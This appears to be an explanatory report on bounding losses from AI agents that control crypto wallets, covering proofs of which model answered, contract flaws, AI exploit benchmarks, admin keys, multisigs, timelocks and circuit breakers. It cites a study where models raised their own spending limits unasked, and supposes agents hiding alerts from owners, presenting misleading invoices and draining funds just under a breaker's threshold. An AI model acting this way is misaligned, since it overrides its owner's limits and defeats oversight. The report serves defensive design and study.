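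Cryptography can keep a model secret while still letting others check its work. Blockworks' *It’s Vitalik’s birthday today — and he’s optimistic on crypto-AI integrations* reports that Buterin thought hiding the model and its training data could deal with such attacks, but that the cryptography might require up to 200 times as much computing power.

### Proving which model answered

A proof of inference is a mathematical certificate that a particular model computed a particular output. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, states what the proof then has to show as

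y = F(W, x, r),

where W is the weights behind the fingerprint, x is the prompt, r is a random seed that the server did not choose, F is the model's computation, and y is the output.

Checking this by rerunning the model would require the weights and a powerful computer. The proof instead breaks the computation into small claims, many of them about sums, since multiplying matrices means adding up products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the prover must give a consistent answer. A prover who starts with a false sum is almost certain to get caught. In Solberg's whole system, Sable, a false proof has about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of passing per attempt.

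Secure hardware establishes something similar. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that a chip with this feature can certify which software it is running, which gives a customer evidence that nobody has tampered with the code. Xia and colleagues note that this method is fast but requires trust in the chip's maker and in the design of the protected area. They also describe having several providers run the same model and a referee settle disagreements, which requires only one of the providers to be honest.

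None of these methods shows that the output is right. If the supplier's false delivery note leads the judge to approve a worthless dataset, the proof will still correctly certify that the judge approved it. A hidden flaw in the model or a forged receipt in the prompt can have the same result. A proof prevents a dishonest operator of the judge from swapping the model or altering the verdict, but it doesn't protect the firm from a dishonest supplier who chooses what the judge reads.

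The method can even help such a supplier a little. In the simplest provable setting, the model always picks its most probable next word, so an input that works in testing is certain to work again. Sable can instead prove a random choice made with an unpredictable seed, but an input that pushes the model strongly towards "approved" will still usually succeed.

The contract also has to fix everything that goes into the proof. Solberg warns that the fingerprint must never come from the server, which could supply one for another model. The checker must also have the full prompt, including any hidden instructions at the start. Otherwise, an operator could add "approve everything" and still produce a valid proof.

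### The cost in late 2026

Proofs have become much faster to produce in a year. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) for a model with 7 billion weights. Sable proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per token. At $2.50 an hour for the processor, the proof costs 6.4 cents. Proving takes about 50 times as long as running the same integer version of the model, and about 90 times as long as running a faster conventional setup on the same hardware.

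Anthropic released a second system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. It handles Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights, roughly 17 billion of them active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor and takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as ordinary use. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) repeats Anthropic's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

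| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proof size | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check | 19 seconds on one processor core | 21 seconds on one thread |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |

A few cents is a reasonable price for a verdict on a 180 USDC purchase, so cost alone no longer rules out a proven judge, but other restrictions matter more. A limit of 1,024 tokens leaves room for a short delivery note but not for a dispute with pages of evidence. By default, FlashProve checks only one output token per proof, which is enough for a one-word verdict but not for the reasoning behind it. Each Sable proof reveals a little of the model, and someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models that are already public, but a supplier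 can rehearse against a public model.

Both systems' proofs also cover an integer version of the model. Ordinary AI services use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the order in which a chip adds numbers, so their results aren't exactly repeatable. In Solberg's test, the integer version of the 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time and scored 81.8% instead of 83.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. An operator who wants to prove that every token was the model's top choice therefore has to run the integer version from the start. FlashProve has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard, but the resulting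 proof gives a narrower assurance.

The proofs are also too large for a contract to check directly, because 19 MB is far more than an Ethereum transaction can carry. Solberg plans to compress a proof by proving that the checking program accepted it, but has built only the first parts. Until this kind of compression works, an outside service has to check the proof and report the result to the contract. That service is an oracle, and the contract can't detect a false report from it.

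## Faults in the contract code

The Code premise fails if the contract has a bug or the blockchain doesn't run it correctly, even if the rule is right and every fact is true.

### Two kinds of mistake

The research firm wants its wallet to pay out at most 200 USDC a day. Suppose the developer's code compares the day's total with 200 before adding the new payment. The total starts each day at zero, so the first payment passes the check whatever its size, and the agent can send all 10,000 USDC in the wallet at once. The program does not meet its specification, the statement of what it should do.

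Suppose instead that the code is correct, but the specification says only that transfers may not exceed 200 USDC a day. The agent approves a stranger to spend 10,000 USDC. An approval isn't a transfer, so the wallet allows it, and the stranger collects the money through the USDC contract. This wallet breaks the Rule premise because its specification left out a harm, whereas the first wallet broke the Code premise.

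Comparing the program with its specification can reveal the first mistake but never the second.

### What audits, tests and proofs establish

In an audit, security specialists read the code for an agreed period and report the flaws they find. A clean report means they found nothing serious in one version of the code, within the parts the client asked them to review. An auditor can also question the specification, for example by asking why it doesn't mention approvals.

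A test runs the code on particular inputs. A fuzzer generates inputs in bulk and checks after each one that a stated property still holds. If the property is "no day's payments exceed 200 USDC", a fuzzer that tries random payments of up to 10,000 USDC will find the first wallet's bug almost immediately, because 98% of those payments are over the cap. It will probably miss a bug that only one exact amount triggers. USDC has six decimal places, so there are 10 billion possible amounts, and a million random tries have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right one.

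Formal verification proves that a property of a contract holds for every possible input. *Neuroforger* (2026) describes rigorous verification as still extremely challenging in practice. It uses language models to construct checkable examples of a contract breaking its specification. Such an example proves that the contract has a flaw, but failing to find one does not prove that the contract has none.

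AI models have started to make full proofs cheaper. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had AI agents write proofs for 35 real contracts, including the main contract of Safe, a widely used smart contract wallet. An agent first writes a readable specification of the contract, starting from a draft that a script makes from the source code. It then proves that the bytecode, the low-level code that Ethereum runs, matches this specification. The proof covers any call from any starting state, unless the call runs out of gas, the fee budget for computation. A program called Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent. For nine of the larger contracts, the proofs took between six and 35 hours each.

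The proofs still depend on several assumptions:

- The mathematical model of Ethereum's virtual machine matches the real one. The model passes the official tests for the Cancun upgrade of 2024, but Ethereum has changed its rules since then.
- Lean's core is correct, and so is its compiler, which handles some of the larger computations.
- The definition of "matches" covers what the owner cares about. It ignores fees and the event logs that contracts publish.

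Such a proof might not catch either of the firm's bugs. If the agent drafts the specification from faulty source code, the specification may contain the same fault and still match the code. The firm also needs to prove that the specification has the property it wants. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou do this for a token, proving that the balances always add up to the total supply and carrying the result over to the bytecode.

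For the wallet, the property to prove would be that no more than 200 USDC leaves in a day by any route. The proof also has to cover the USDC contract, unless it shows that the wallet never approves another address to spend its USDC.

### Balancer's rounding error

Balancer is an exchange where people deposit tokens in shared pools and traders swap against them. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from its second version, across nine networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Rekt's *Balancer* reports that they took over $128 million in just over an hour. The code rounded some numbers in the wrong direction. According to Rekt, a comment left by the developers said the effect was "expected to be minimal".

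Several audits had come close to finding the flaw. In April 2021, Trail of Bits, a security firm, reviewed a version that didn't yet contain it and found similar rounding problems. In October 2021, the firm reported the same flaw in another type of pool but couldn't determine whether anyone could exploit it there, so it marked the finding as "undetermined severity". In September 2022, it reviewed the type of pool that was later robbed, but that review didn't cover the relevant mathematics library. OpenZeppelin, another audit firm, had also checked versions that predated the flaw, according to its staff members Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025).

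An audit found the flaw four years early, but nobody worked out how much money such small errors could add up to. Trail of Bits points out that an error of the smallest amount a token can represent may look trivial when a fuzzer finds it, but become profitable to exploit in a pool with little money and unusual settings.

The specification was also too weak. Developers commonly require that rounding favour the exchange over the trader, but Trail of Bits now considers this rule insufficient when a user combines several operations. Proving that each operation obeyed the rule might therefore not have prevented the loss. A stronger specification would require that, at constant prices, no sequence of trades lets a trader take out more value than they put in.

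Trail of Bits also recommends secondary controls, including limits on how fast money can leave. Such limits would cap the loss from undiscovered flaws, but they would also slow withdrawals by honest depositors.

### Models that look for the fault

Balancer's flaw was in public code for years before anyone used it, but a capable model might find such a flaw much sooner. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, tested this ability on SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent gets the source code, a simulated copy of the blockchain and an hour to steal from the contract. It succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 of the network's own coin.

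The Block covered the results in *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* (2 December 2025). With eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 (51%), for a simulated $550.1 million. Because the models might have read about the older attacks in training, Xiao and colleagues separately examined contracts that attackers exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Three models together succeeded on 19 of these (56%), worth up to $4.6 million. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, exploited 13 of 20. A year earlier, the success rate on such contracts was 2%. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the value, so the success rates are a more reliable guide than the dollar totals.

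Every contract in the benchmark has a known flaw, so these rates don't show how common flaws are. Xiao and colleagues also had two models search 2,849 recently launched token contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. One model's search of the whole set cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. A thief scanning at random would barely have broken even, but a malicious model has only one contract to search, and $1.22 is well within the firm's daily cap.

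EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests repair as well as attack. It uses flaws from 40 audits, most of them from public contests. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports 117 flaws and an exploit score of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released six months earlier. Reports at launch gave 120 flaws and a best score of 72.2%. The exploit test had only 24 flaws at launch, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*.

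Two critiques appeared within weeks. OpenZeppelin (2026) judged at least four of the flaws labelled high-severity to be impossible to exploit, and warned that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 real attacks that happened after the models' release. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but five agents completed no exploits in 110 attempts. That result is hard to dismiss, even though both critiques come from people with a stake in human expertise: OpenZeppelin sells audits, and one of the three researchers works at BlockSec, a security firm.

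In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (May 2026) ran Anthropic's models on 12 contracts from an updated SCONE-bench, all with exploits reported after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. The sample is small, and a model that succeeds on 78% of such contracts would still have about a 5% chance of exploiting all 12.

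A better model probably explains part of the increase from 0 of 110 to 12 of 12, but the tests also differed. Cheng and colleagues allowed eight attempts per contract. Agents in the original SCONE-bench start with a million coins, while Peng and colleagues required their agents to obtain the tokens for the attack.

Published scores on contracts seem to stop in mid-2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 100% on ExploitBench for a model from the second half of the year, but that benchmark uses flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome. The score suggests that models have kept getting better at exploiting software, though it doesn't measure how well they exploit contracts.

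In all of these benchmarks, the test agents are outsiders, whereas the firm's agent has permission to call functions that outsiders can't, so it can reach more of the code. It has far less money than the test agents in SCONE-bench, but it could borrow some or tell an accomplice about the flaw. Because of these differences, the benchmarks don't measure how likely a particular agent is to escape its cap, but their results make it unsafe to assume that an obscure flaw will stay hidden.

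### Finding and repairing faults first

Developers can run the same models on a contract before putting money in it. The table gives results from two benchmarks. For EVMbench, it combines Claude Opus 4.6's score for finding flaws with GPT-5.3-Codex's scores for the other two tasks. The finding and repair scores are launch figures from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 541 real attacks, and its row gives the scores of the top agent, which ran GPT-5.5.

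| Benchmark | Finding flaws | Exploiting them | Repairing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, February 2026 | 45.6% | 71.0% | 41.5% |
| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

The attack and defence tasks aren't equally hard, which may partly explain why attack looks easier in both rows. In CyberChainBench, for example, the agent is told which function contains the flaw it has to exploit. The benchmark's exploit score is also an average share of the real attacker's profit, not a success rate.

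Contracts are difficult to repair because they have to remain usable. Huang and colleagues test each repaired contract by replaying the original attack and then some legitimate transactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but most came close to refusing every transaction, and only 1.1% both stopped the attack and let all the legitimate transactions through.

A defender also has to find every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a scan has a 47.5% chance of finding any given flaw, the highest detection rate in Peng and colleagues' rerun of EVMbench. If a contract has five flaws and the chances are independent, the scan finds all five about 2% of the time. Scanning with several models would help, as long as the models don't miss the same flaws.

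Defenders have the advantage of acting before attackers. A developer who scans a contract with the best available model before launch can remove the flaws that model finds, so the remaining danger comes from better models released later. If nobody can change the contract, the developer can't repair the flaws those models find. Huang and colleagues could test repairs on only 94 of their 541 cases, partly because most of the contracts had no mechanism for replacing their code. Adding such a mechanism creates an admin key, which has its own risks.

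Outside researchers are also using AI to find more flaws. Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, writes that Immunefi, a platform that pays for bug reports, received 136% more of them in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. Many are invalid or duplicates, so genuine warnings can get lost. Developers may also have little time for repairs. *The End of Long Embargoes*, an article in the newsletter In Bitcoin We Trust, describes a private report of a flaw in BTCPay Server, a payment program for merchants. Within days, attackers had found the same flaw independently and were stealing money.

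A stronger model can't overturn a proof whose assumptions hold, and proofs are becoming easier to maintain. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou report that when one contract's source code changed, an AI agent updated the proof in under two hours, while the original proof took eighteen.

### Why a cap is easier to verify than a lending market

A contract that only enforces a daily cap needs very little code. It stores the cap, the date and the day's total, and for each payment it does one addition and one comparison. The owner can prove in a few lines that the day's payments never exceed the cap.

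Even so, the proof has to show that no other function can move money or reset the total. It also has to show that the addition behaves like ordinary addition, because in Solidity before version 0.8, a sum too large to store silently wraps around to a small number. Both checks are manageable for a program of this size.

A lending market has to handle collateral, interest, outside prices and forced sales, which all affect one another. It also divides and rounds, as Balancer's pools did. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's agents verified the core contracts of two lending platforms, Morpho and Compound, so size alone no longer rules out verification. Those proofs show that the bytecode matches a specification, but somebody still has to decide what would make a lending market safe, and that takes more than one sentence to state.

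The case for small contracts is therefore strong, but it applies only to money that stays in them. Suppose the $1,000,000 vault's agent may deposit up to $100,000 a day in a Balancer pool. If it deposits the maximum each day, after ten days all the money depends on Balancer's code, even though the agent never exceeded the cap. To keep the benefit of the simple contract, the owner also needs to limit the total amount deposited elsewhere. A short contract can also lack a rule it needs, as the Resolv theft showed.

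### When the blockchain itself fails

A correct contract still depends on the network that runs it. During congestion, more transactions are submitted than the blocks can hold, so fees rise and transactions with low fees wait. This delay can't break a cap, because the contract checks each payment against the day's total when the payment runs. But it can cause other losses, for instance if the agent is trying to add collateral to a loan before a deadline.

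A delay can also postpone the owner's attempt to stop the agent. In the vault example, the owner stops the agent after 72 hours and loses at most $400,000. If congestion delays the stop by an hour, the fault can reach a fifth calendar day, which raises the maximum loss to $500,000. The daily cap still holds, but the Response premise fails for that hour.

Validators can also leave a transaction out on purpose. On Ethereum, a different validator usually proposes each block, so a thief would need nearly all of them to cooperate. If 90% refused to include the owner's stop transaction, it would still enter a block in about two minutes on average. On a network where one company orders the transactions, that company could hold back the stop by itself.

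Sometimes the network replaces its most recent blocks with others, which can reverse a payment that is not yet final. The cap still holds, because the reversal also undoes the payment's addition to the running total. If the agent has paid 200 USDC and the network reverses the block, the wallet gets its 200 USDC back and the total returns to zero.

A reversed payment can cause a loss if someone outside the ledger has already acted on it. Suppose the agent sends 200 USDC through a bridge, a service that takes money on one network and pays it out on another. The bridge pays out at once, the first network reverses the original payment, and the agent sends another 200. The bridge has now paid out 400 USDC in one day, but the wallet has paid only 200, so the bridge loses the difference. The bridge can prevent this by waiting until the payment is final before paying out.

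The people who run a network can also change its rules. After the Balancer theft, the operators of the Berachain network did this and recovered $12.8 million, according to the news site AMBCrypto. They used a hard fork, an update that the network's computers have to install to stay on the same ledger. This helped the victims, but the same power could override any contract, including one that enforces a cap. The operators of a large network are unlikely to use it to lift one firm's limit of 200 USDC.

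A bug in the network's own software is a more plausible way for a cap to break. If one computer miscalculates the day's total, the others reject its result. But if most of them run software with the same bug, they can agree on the wrong total and let the payment through. AI can find such bugs. In October 2026, according to the In Bitcoin We Trust article, this led the maintainers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running Bitcoin, to stop imposing long periods of secrecy on flaws that an AI model could easily discover.

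## Who can change the limits

Developers can repair a faulty contract only if it gives someone the power to change it. The Control premise requires that neither the model nor anyone who hijacks it can use that power. If the research firm's agent gains that power, it can raise the wallet's cap from 200 USDC a day to 10,000 and then empty the wallet in one payment. The contract will allow the payment because it is within the new cap.

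How hard this is depends on who may change the limit:

| Who can change the limit | What has to go wrong for it to vanish | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|
| The holder of one admin key | Someone steals the key or deceives its holder | Next block |
| Any three of five signers | Someone compromises or deceives three of them | Next block |
| Token holders, by vote | Someone gathers enough votes | After the vote |
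| Any of these, after a 48-hour wait | The same, and nobody cancels the change in time | 48 hours later |
| Nobody | The limit can't be changed, but it may contain a fault | Never |

### Admin keys and replaceable code

In the simplest arrangement, the contract stores one administrator's address and accepts new settings only from that address. Anyone with the private key for that address can act as the administrator. According to Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025), such a key may have to stay on an internet-connected computer if the administrator needs it often or urgently.

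The harm a thief can do with the administrator's key depends on what the contract lets the administrator change. If the key can only set the daily cap, the code can refuse any cap above 500 USDC, so a thief who controls both the key and the agent can take at most 500 USDC a day. If the key can replace the code, the thief can remove that limit.

An Ethereum contract can't normally edit its own code, so developers who want replaceable code use two contracts. The first, called a proxy, holds the money and runs the code in the second. The administrator can change the rules by pointing the proxy to a different contract. The new code can leave out the cap, the allowlist and the maximum of 500, and any audit or proof of the old code doesn't apply to it.

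Trail of Bits cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, that compromised keys accounted for 43.8% of the money stolen in crypto hacks in 2024. The estimate covers all kinds of keys, so it doesn't measure how often thieves use an admin key to lift a limit. The pattern seems to have continued. The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) reports CertiK's view that the largest breaches of 2026 came from compromised credentials and devices, not contract bugs.

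### Approval by several signers

A contract can require several people to approve a change, an arrangement called a multisig (short for multi-signature). On Raydium, an exchange on Solana, three of four signers can install new code for one of the trading programs, according to Raydium's documentation. Three of five signers in a different group can change that program's fees.

Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. With a single admin key, there is a 5% chance that an attacker can change the limit. If two of five signers must agree, the chance is about 2.3%, and if three of five must agree, it is about 0.12%. But a higher threshold also means that fewer lost keys can block changes to the limit. If four of five must sign, losing two keys prevents any further change.

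The calculation assumes that the signers fail independently. If all five rely on the same screen to see what they are signing, and there is a 1% chance that someone falsifies it, the overall risk is at least 1% no matter how many signatures the contract requires. The same applies if all five trust a description of the change from one colleague or AI agent.

A multisig also doesn't reduce the damage once an attacker has enough signatures. Trail of Bits notes that the attacker can act immediately after obtaining the last one.

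### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, authorised signers at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, approved what looked like a routine transfer from a multisig wallet. According to the NUS FinTech Lab at the National University of Singapore, the transaction changed the wallet's code and gave the attackers control. Bybit (2025) reported that they took over 400,000 ether and stETH, worth more than $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

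The signers had the authority to approve the transaction but didn't know what it would do. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they hadn't verified its full details. Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. A security researcher quoted in the article says such systems can miss this kind of attack because a transaction approved through deception may look normal.

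Without separate protection, a daily cap in the wallet's code would probably not have saved the money, because the attackers could have removed it along with the rest of the old code.

Trail of Bits' *Safer cold storage on Ethereum* (2025) recommends dividing control between one group that can send money to approved addresses within the limits and another that can change the limits. Neither group can do the other's job. The article suggests requiring two of three signers for spending and four of seven for changes. A thief who gains control of the spending group is still restricted by the daily limit and the list of addresses. A thief who controls the other group can add an address to the list, but needs the spending group to send anything there.

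An AI agent with a wallet plays the role of the spending group. An owner who wants protection from a malicious model should assume the agent is already compromised, so the limits hold only if the group that can change them is secure.

### Votes by token holders

Contracts with many users often let the holders of a token vote on changes, usually with one vote per token. An attacker with enough votes can then remove a limit without deceiving anyone or stealing a key. The number of votes needed depends on how many other people vote. At Drift, a trading platform on Solana, a proposal passes if holders cast at least 2% of the tokens in circulation for it and fewer against it, according to Blockworks' *Velocity Token Transparency Filing*. If nobody else votes, someone who holds 2% can pass a proposal alone.

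An attacker may need to hold the tokens only briefly. In April 2022, someone used a very short loan to take over the vote at Beanstalk, a project that issued a dollar token. The security firm Halborn reports that the attacker controlled 79% of the votes and needed only two-thirds. The vote sent the project's funds to the attacker. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) put the loss at about $77 million in users' assets, excluding Beanstalk's own tokens. Schneier's *Clever Cryptocurrency Theft* (2022) puts the transfer at $182 million, which presumably includes those tokens.

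If the agent's allowlist includes the token used to vote on the contract's rules, a malicious model could buy that token within its daily cap and then vote to raise the cap, unless the owner has also blocked voting.

### A waiting period of 48 hours

A timelock is a contract that delays an approved change before it takes effect. During the delay, anyone can see the pending change on the ledger, and someone with the right key can cancel it.

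The $1,000,000 vault has caps of $20,000 per payment and $100,000 per calendar day. If a malicious model gets control of the admin key at 11 pm on Monday and requests that both caps rise to $1,000,000, the timelock holds the request until 11 pm on Wednesday. Meanwhile, the model can spend as much as the old caps allow.

Suppose the owner sees an alert at 9 am on Tuesday, cancels the change, replaces the admin key and revokes the agent's permission to spend. The model could have taken up to $100,000 on Monday and another $100,000 on Tuesday, but the other $800,000 is safe. If the owner cancels the change but leaves the agent running, the model can keep taking up to $100,000 a day.

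If nobody is watching, the model takes $300,000 by Wednesday evening under the old caps. When the new caps take effect at 11 pm, the model takes the remaining $700,000 in one payment. The waiting period delays the total loss by two days.

If the owner cancels the change and stops the agent before the waiting period ends, the most that can be lost is what the old caps allow for any fault lasting that long. Otherwise, the whole vault can be lost.

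In the earlier examples, nobody could change the caps, and an owner who took 72 hours to stop the agent could lose at most $400,000. If the agent can get the caps changed after 48 hours, the same owner can lose the full $1,000,000. A four-day waiting period would bring the maximum back to $400,000.

Attackers can choose when the waiting period starts. With a 48-hour wait, a change requested at 6 pm on Friday takes effect at 6 pm on Sunday, when a firm that works only on weekdays is closed. That firm needs a wait of more than 63 hours for the change to still be pending at 9 am on Monday, and a longer one to cover public holidays.

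Beanstalk had a waiting period of one day. According to Trail of Bits, nobody was monitoring it, and the theft was preventable. The firm calls a timelock without proper monitoring "worthless". It still helps a little, since somebody may notice by chance, but an owner can't rely on that when working out a worst-case limit.

Trail of Bits suggests comparing each pending change with the changes the team expected, so the watcher doesn't need to audit new code within 48 hours. An unexpected change is reason enough to cancel, and the team can investigate afterwards. This check is less useful if an attacker has altered a change the team expected. In that case, someone has to compare the code itself.

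Changes to the waiting period must also be delayed. If the administrator can set it to zero at once, an attacker who gains that power will do so first. In *DeFi Wrapper roles and permissions*, Lido, a service for earning interest on ether, describes a timelock that is its own administrator, so changes to its roles also have to go through the timelock.

An owner should be able to lower the agent's spending cap immediately, for example from $100,000 to $10,000, because a mistaken cut would only delay some payments. The contract can compare the new cap with the old one and delay only increases.

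The cancel key is less dangerous than the admin key, so one person may be able to hold it alone. But someone who steals it can block every repair. If the agent can use it, a malicious model could cancel the replacement of a faulty contract it plans to exploit.

### The Drift theft

On 1 April 2026, attackers used Drift's administrative controls to steal about $280 million according to early reports, or $295 million according to Drift's later *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026). Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, quotes the company's statement describing a "rapid takeover" of the administrative powers of its Security Council, which could change the platform's rules. According to Drift's account in Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*, the attacker used this control to remove all the preset withdrawal limits. Drift said that no bug in its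 contracts had caused the attack.

The limits were therefore gone when they were most needed. Drift had changed the council's multisig less than a week earlier. Blockworks reports that the new version required only two of five signatures and had no waiting period. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm quoted by The Hacker News (2026), said this removed the platform's "last line of defense".

A 48-hour wait might well have saved the money. Outsiders noticed the attack the same day, though perhaps only because money was leaving. A pending rule change is easier to overlook, so Drift would have needed someone whose job was to watch for one.

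Drift's token holders had to follow a much slower process. Blockworks lists four days of voting, a two-day cooldown and a further two-day wait, or eight days in all. But the Security Council could bypass a vote in an emergency, and the attacker used the council's powers. An owner should therefore judge a contract by the quickest way to change each limit, since a long wait on one route doesn't help if another route has none.

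Drift has since reopened as Velocity Exchange. It now divides its admin keys into cold, warm and hot tiers, and puts changes made with the warm keys behind a timelock.

### Rules that nobody can change

Bybit and Drift could both have avoided the danger from administrators if nobody had been able to change the rules. Trail of Bits treats unchangeable rules as the most mature design because there is no admin key to steal. It names two Ethereum platforms, Uniswap and Liquity, that come close, though both keep very limited powers over fees and incentives.

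But a fault in an unchangeable contract is permanent. The developers can publish a corrected version, but users have to move their money to it themselves, and some may not hear about the fault in time. Nobody can intervene in an emergency or adjust a setting when the market changes. Trail of Bits therefore recommends that unchangeable contracts be simple and extremely well tested, a requirement that suits a spending cap better than a lending market.

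If somebody can change the rules, the limit depends on that person protecting their keys and checking changes carefully. A waiting period makes this less risky but delays repairs. Suppose a developer finds a bug that lets one function reset the firm's daily total, and submits corrected code. During a 48-hour waiting period, anyone can compare the new code with the old, work out what was wrong, and exploit it. The developer may need to stop payments or move the money first, which requires a separate power.

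Separate groups and waiting periods also add complexity. Trail of Bits warns that they can lead to bugs and wrong settings, so an owner who adds these safeguards may introduce a new weakness.

The choice is easier for one firm's agent wallet than for a platform with thousands of users. The firm could give the wallet a fixed cap of 200 USDC a day and keep only 1,000 USDC in it, with the other 9,000 in a separate treasury account. If the firm finds a fault or needs a higher cap, it can set up a new wallet and send the next top-up there, without changing the old one. A fault in the old wallet can cost the firm only the money inside it.

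The firm also needs a way to recover what is left in the old wallet. At 200 USDC a day, withdrawing 1,000 takes five days. A function that lets the owner send the balance anywhere would be quicker, but anyone who stole the owner's key could empty the wallet. The function could instead send money only to the treasury, whose address the developer writes into the code at the start. A thief could then interrupt the agent's work but couldn't take the money. But if the firm loses the treasury's key, it can't give the wallet a new treasury address, and the function becomes useless.

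In this design, the treasury key matters most, because anyone who controls it can take the 9,000 USDC or fund a new wallet with no cap.

### Keeping that power out of the agent's reach

*I-HITL*, a study by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, found that nine of the ten models tested raised their own spending limits at least once without being asked (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026). An owner therefore can't assume that a model will leave a limit alone unless told to change it.

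The agent must have no way to change its own limits. Keeping the admin key out of the agent's wallet isn't enough, because the agent may have access to the computer where the owner stores the key, or to an account that can reset the owner's password. It may also be able to edit the software that prepares changes for signature. The owner should check every way the limits can be changed, including the procedure for a lost key, to make sure none depends on a device or account the agent can use.

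An agent can also influence the people who control its limits. In the earlier example, the agent asks the firm's owner for a higher cap so that it can pay a supplier a deposit of 3,000 USDC. Keeping the owner's key on a separate device doesn't prevent this influence if the owner's only evidence is the invoice the agent attached. The owner could call the supplier on a number obtained before the request, and check the new cap on the device that signs it. If the deposit is genuine, the owner can pay it directly and leave the agent's cap at 200.

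The same applies to whoever watches the waiting period. If the firm's agent sorts the owner's messages, it could hide the alert about a pending change or describe the change as routine maintenance. The alert should come from software the agent can't edit and go to a device it can't use.

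## Pauses, delays and deposits

An alert limits the loss only if someone acts on it in time. This is the Response premise, which matters whenever an agent's allowance refills.

### An hour, three days and thirty days

The earlier vault, capped at $100,000 per calendar day, can lose $200,000 if the owner stops the agent after an hour and $400,000 after three days. If the owner's software refills the vault every night, the loss can reach $3.1 million after thirty days. A lifetime cap limits the loss to $150,000 in all three cases, unless the owner signs a new permission whenever the old one runs out.

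At $20,000 per payment, the agent can spend the day's $100,000 allowance in five payments, which takes about a minute on Ethereum. An owner who reacts after half an hour has already lost that money and can only save the next day's allowance. The daily cap still gives the owner time to limit the loss, because without it the whole vault could be gone in ten minutes.

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, model the loss from an attack as the damage per unit of time multiplied by the time until someone contains the attack. They timed 52 emergency interventions on blockchains. The median time was about 30 minutes when a few keyholders could act and 60 to 90 minutes when a council had to agree. Votes took days to weeks.

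Their timing starts at the first credible alert, so it leaves out the time before anyone notices. In March 2022, thieves took $625 million from Ronin, a bridge between networks, and nobody noticed for six days. If the vault's owner takes six days to notice and 30 minutes to act, the fault can extend into eight calendar days and cost $800,000. Noticing after one day instead would save $500,000, far more than the owner could save by acting faster after the alert.

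### Stops that trigger themselves

A contract can also stop payments without waiting for a person. The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* quotes Meir Bank of Fluid Protocol, who argued that a hacked platform can lose everything in seconds and that its team usually reacts too late. He was promoting ERC-7265, a proposed standard for "circuit breakers", which are contracts that measure how much money is leaving. When the amount passes a threshold, the breaker either refuses further withdrawals or holds the money for a waiting period, depending on its settings.

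Suppose the vault's agent normally spends $50,000 a day, and the owner adds a breaker that trips if a payment would take the last 24 hours' total above $80,000. The breaker refuses that payment and every later one until the owner resets it. An agent that tries to drain the vault at once therefore gets at most $80,000, even if the owner is away for a month. But a malicious model that reads the threshold can take $80,000 every 24 hours without tripping the breaker, which adds up to $2.4 million in thirty days.

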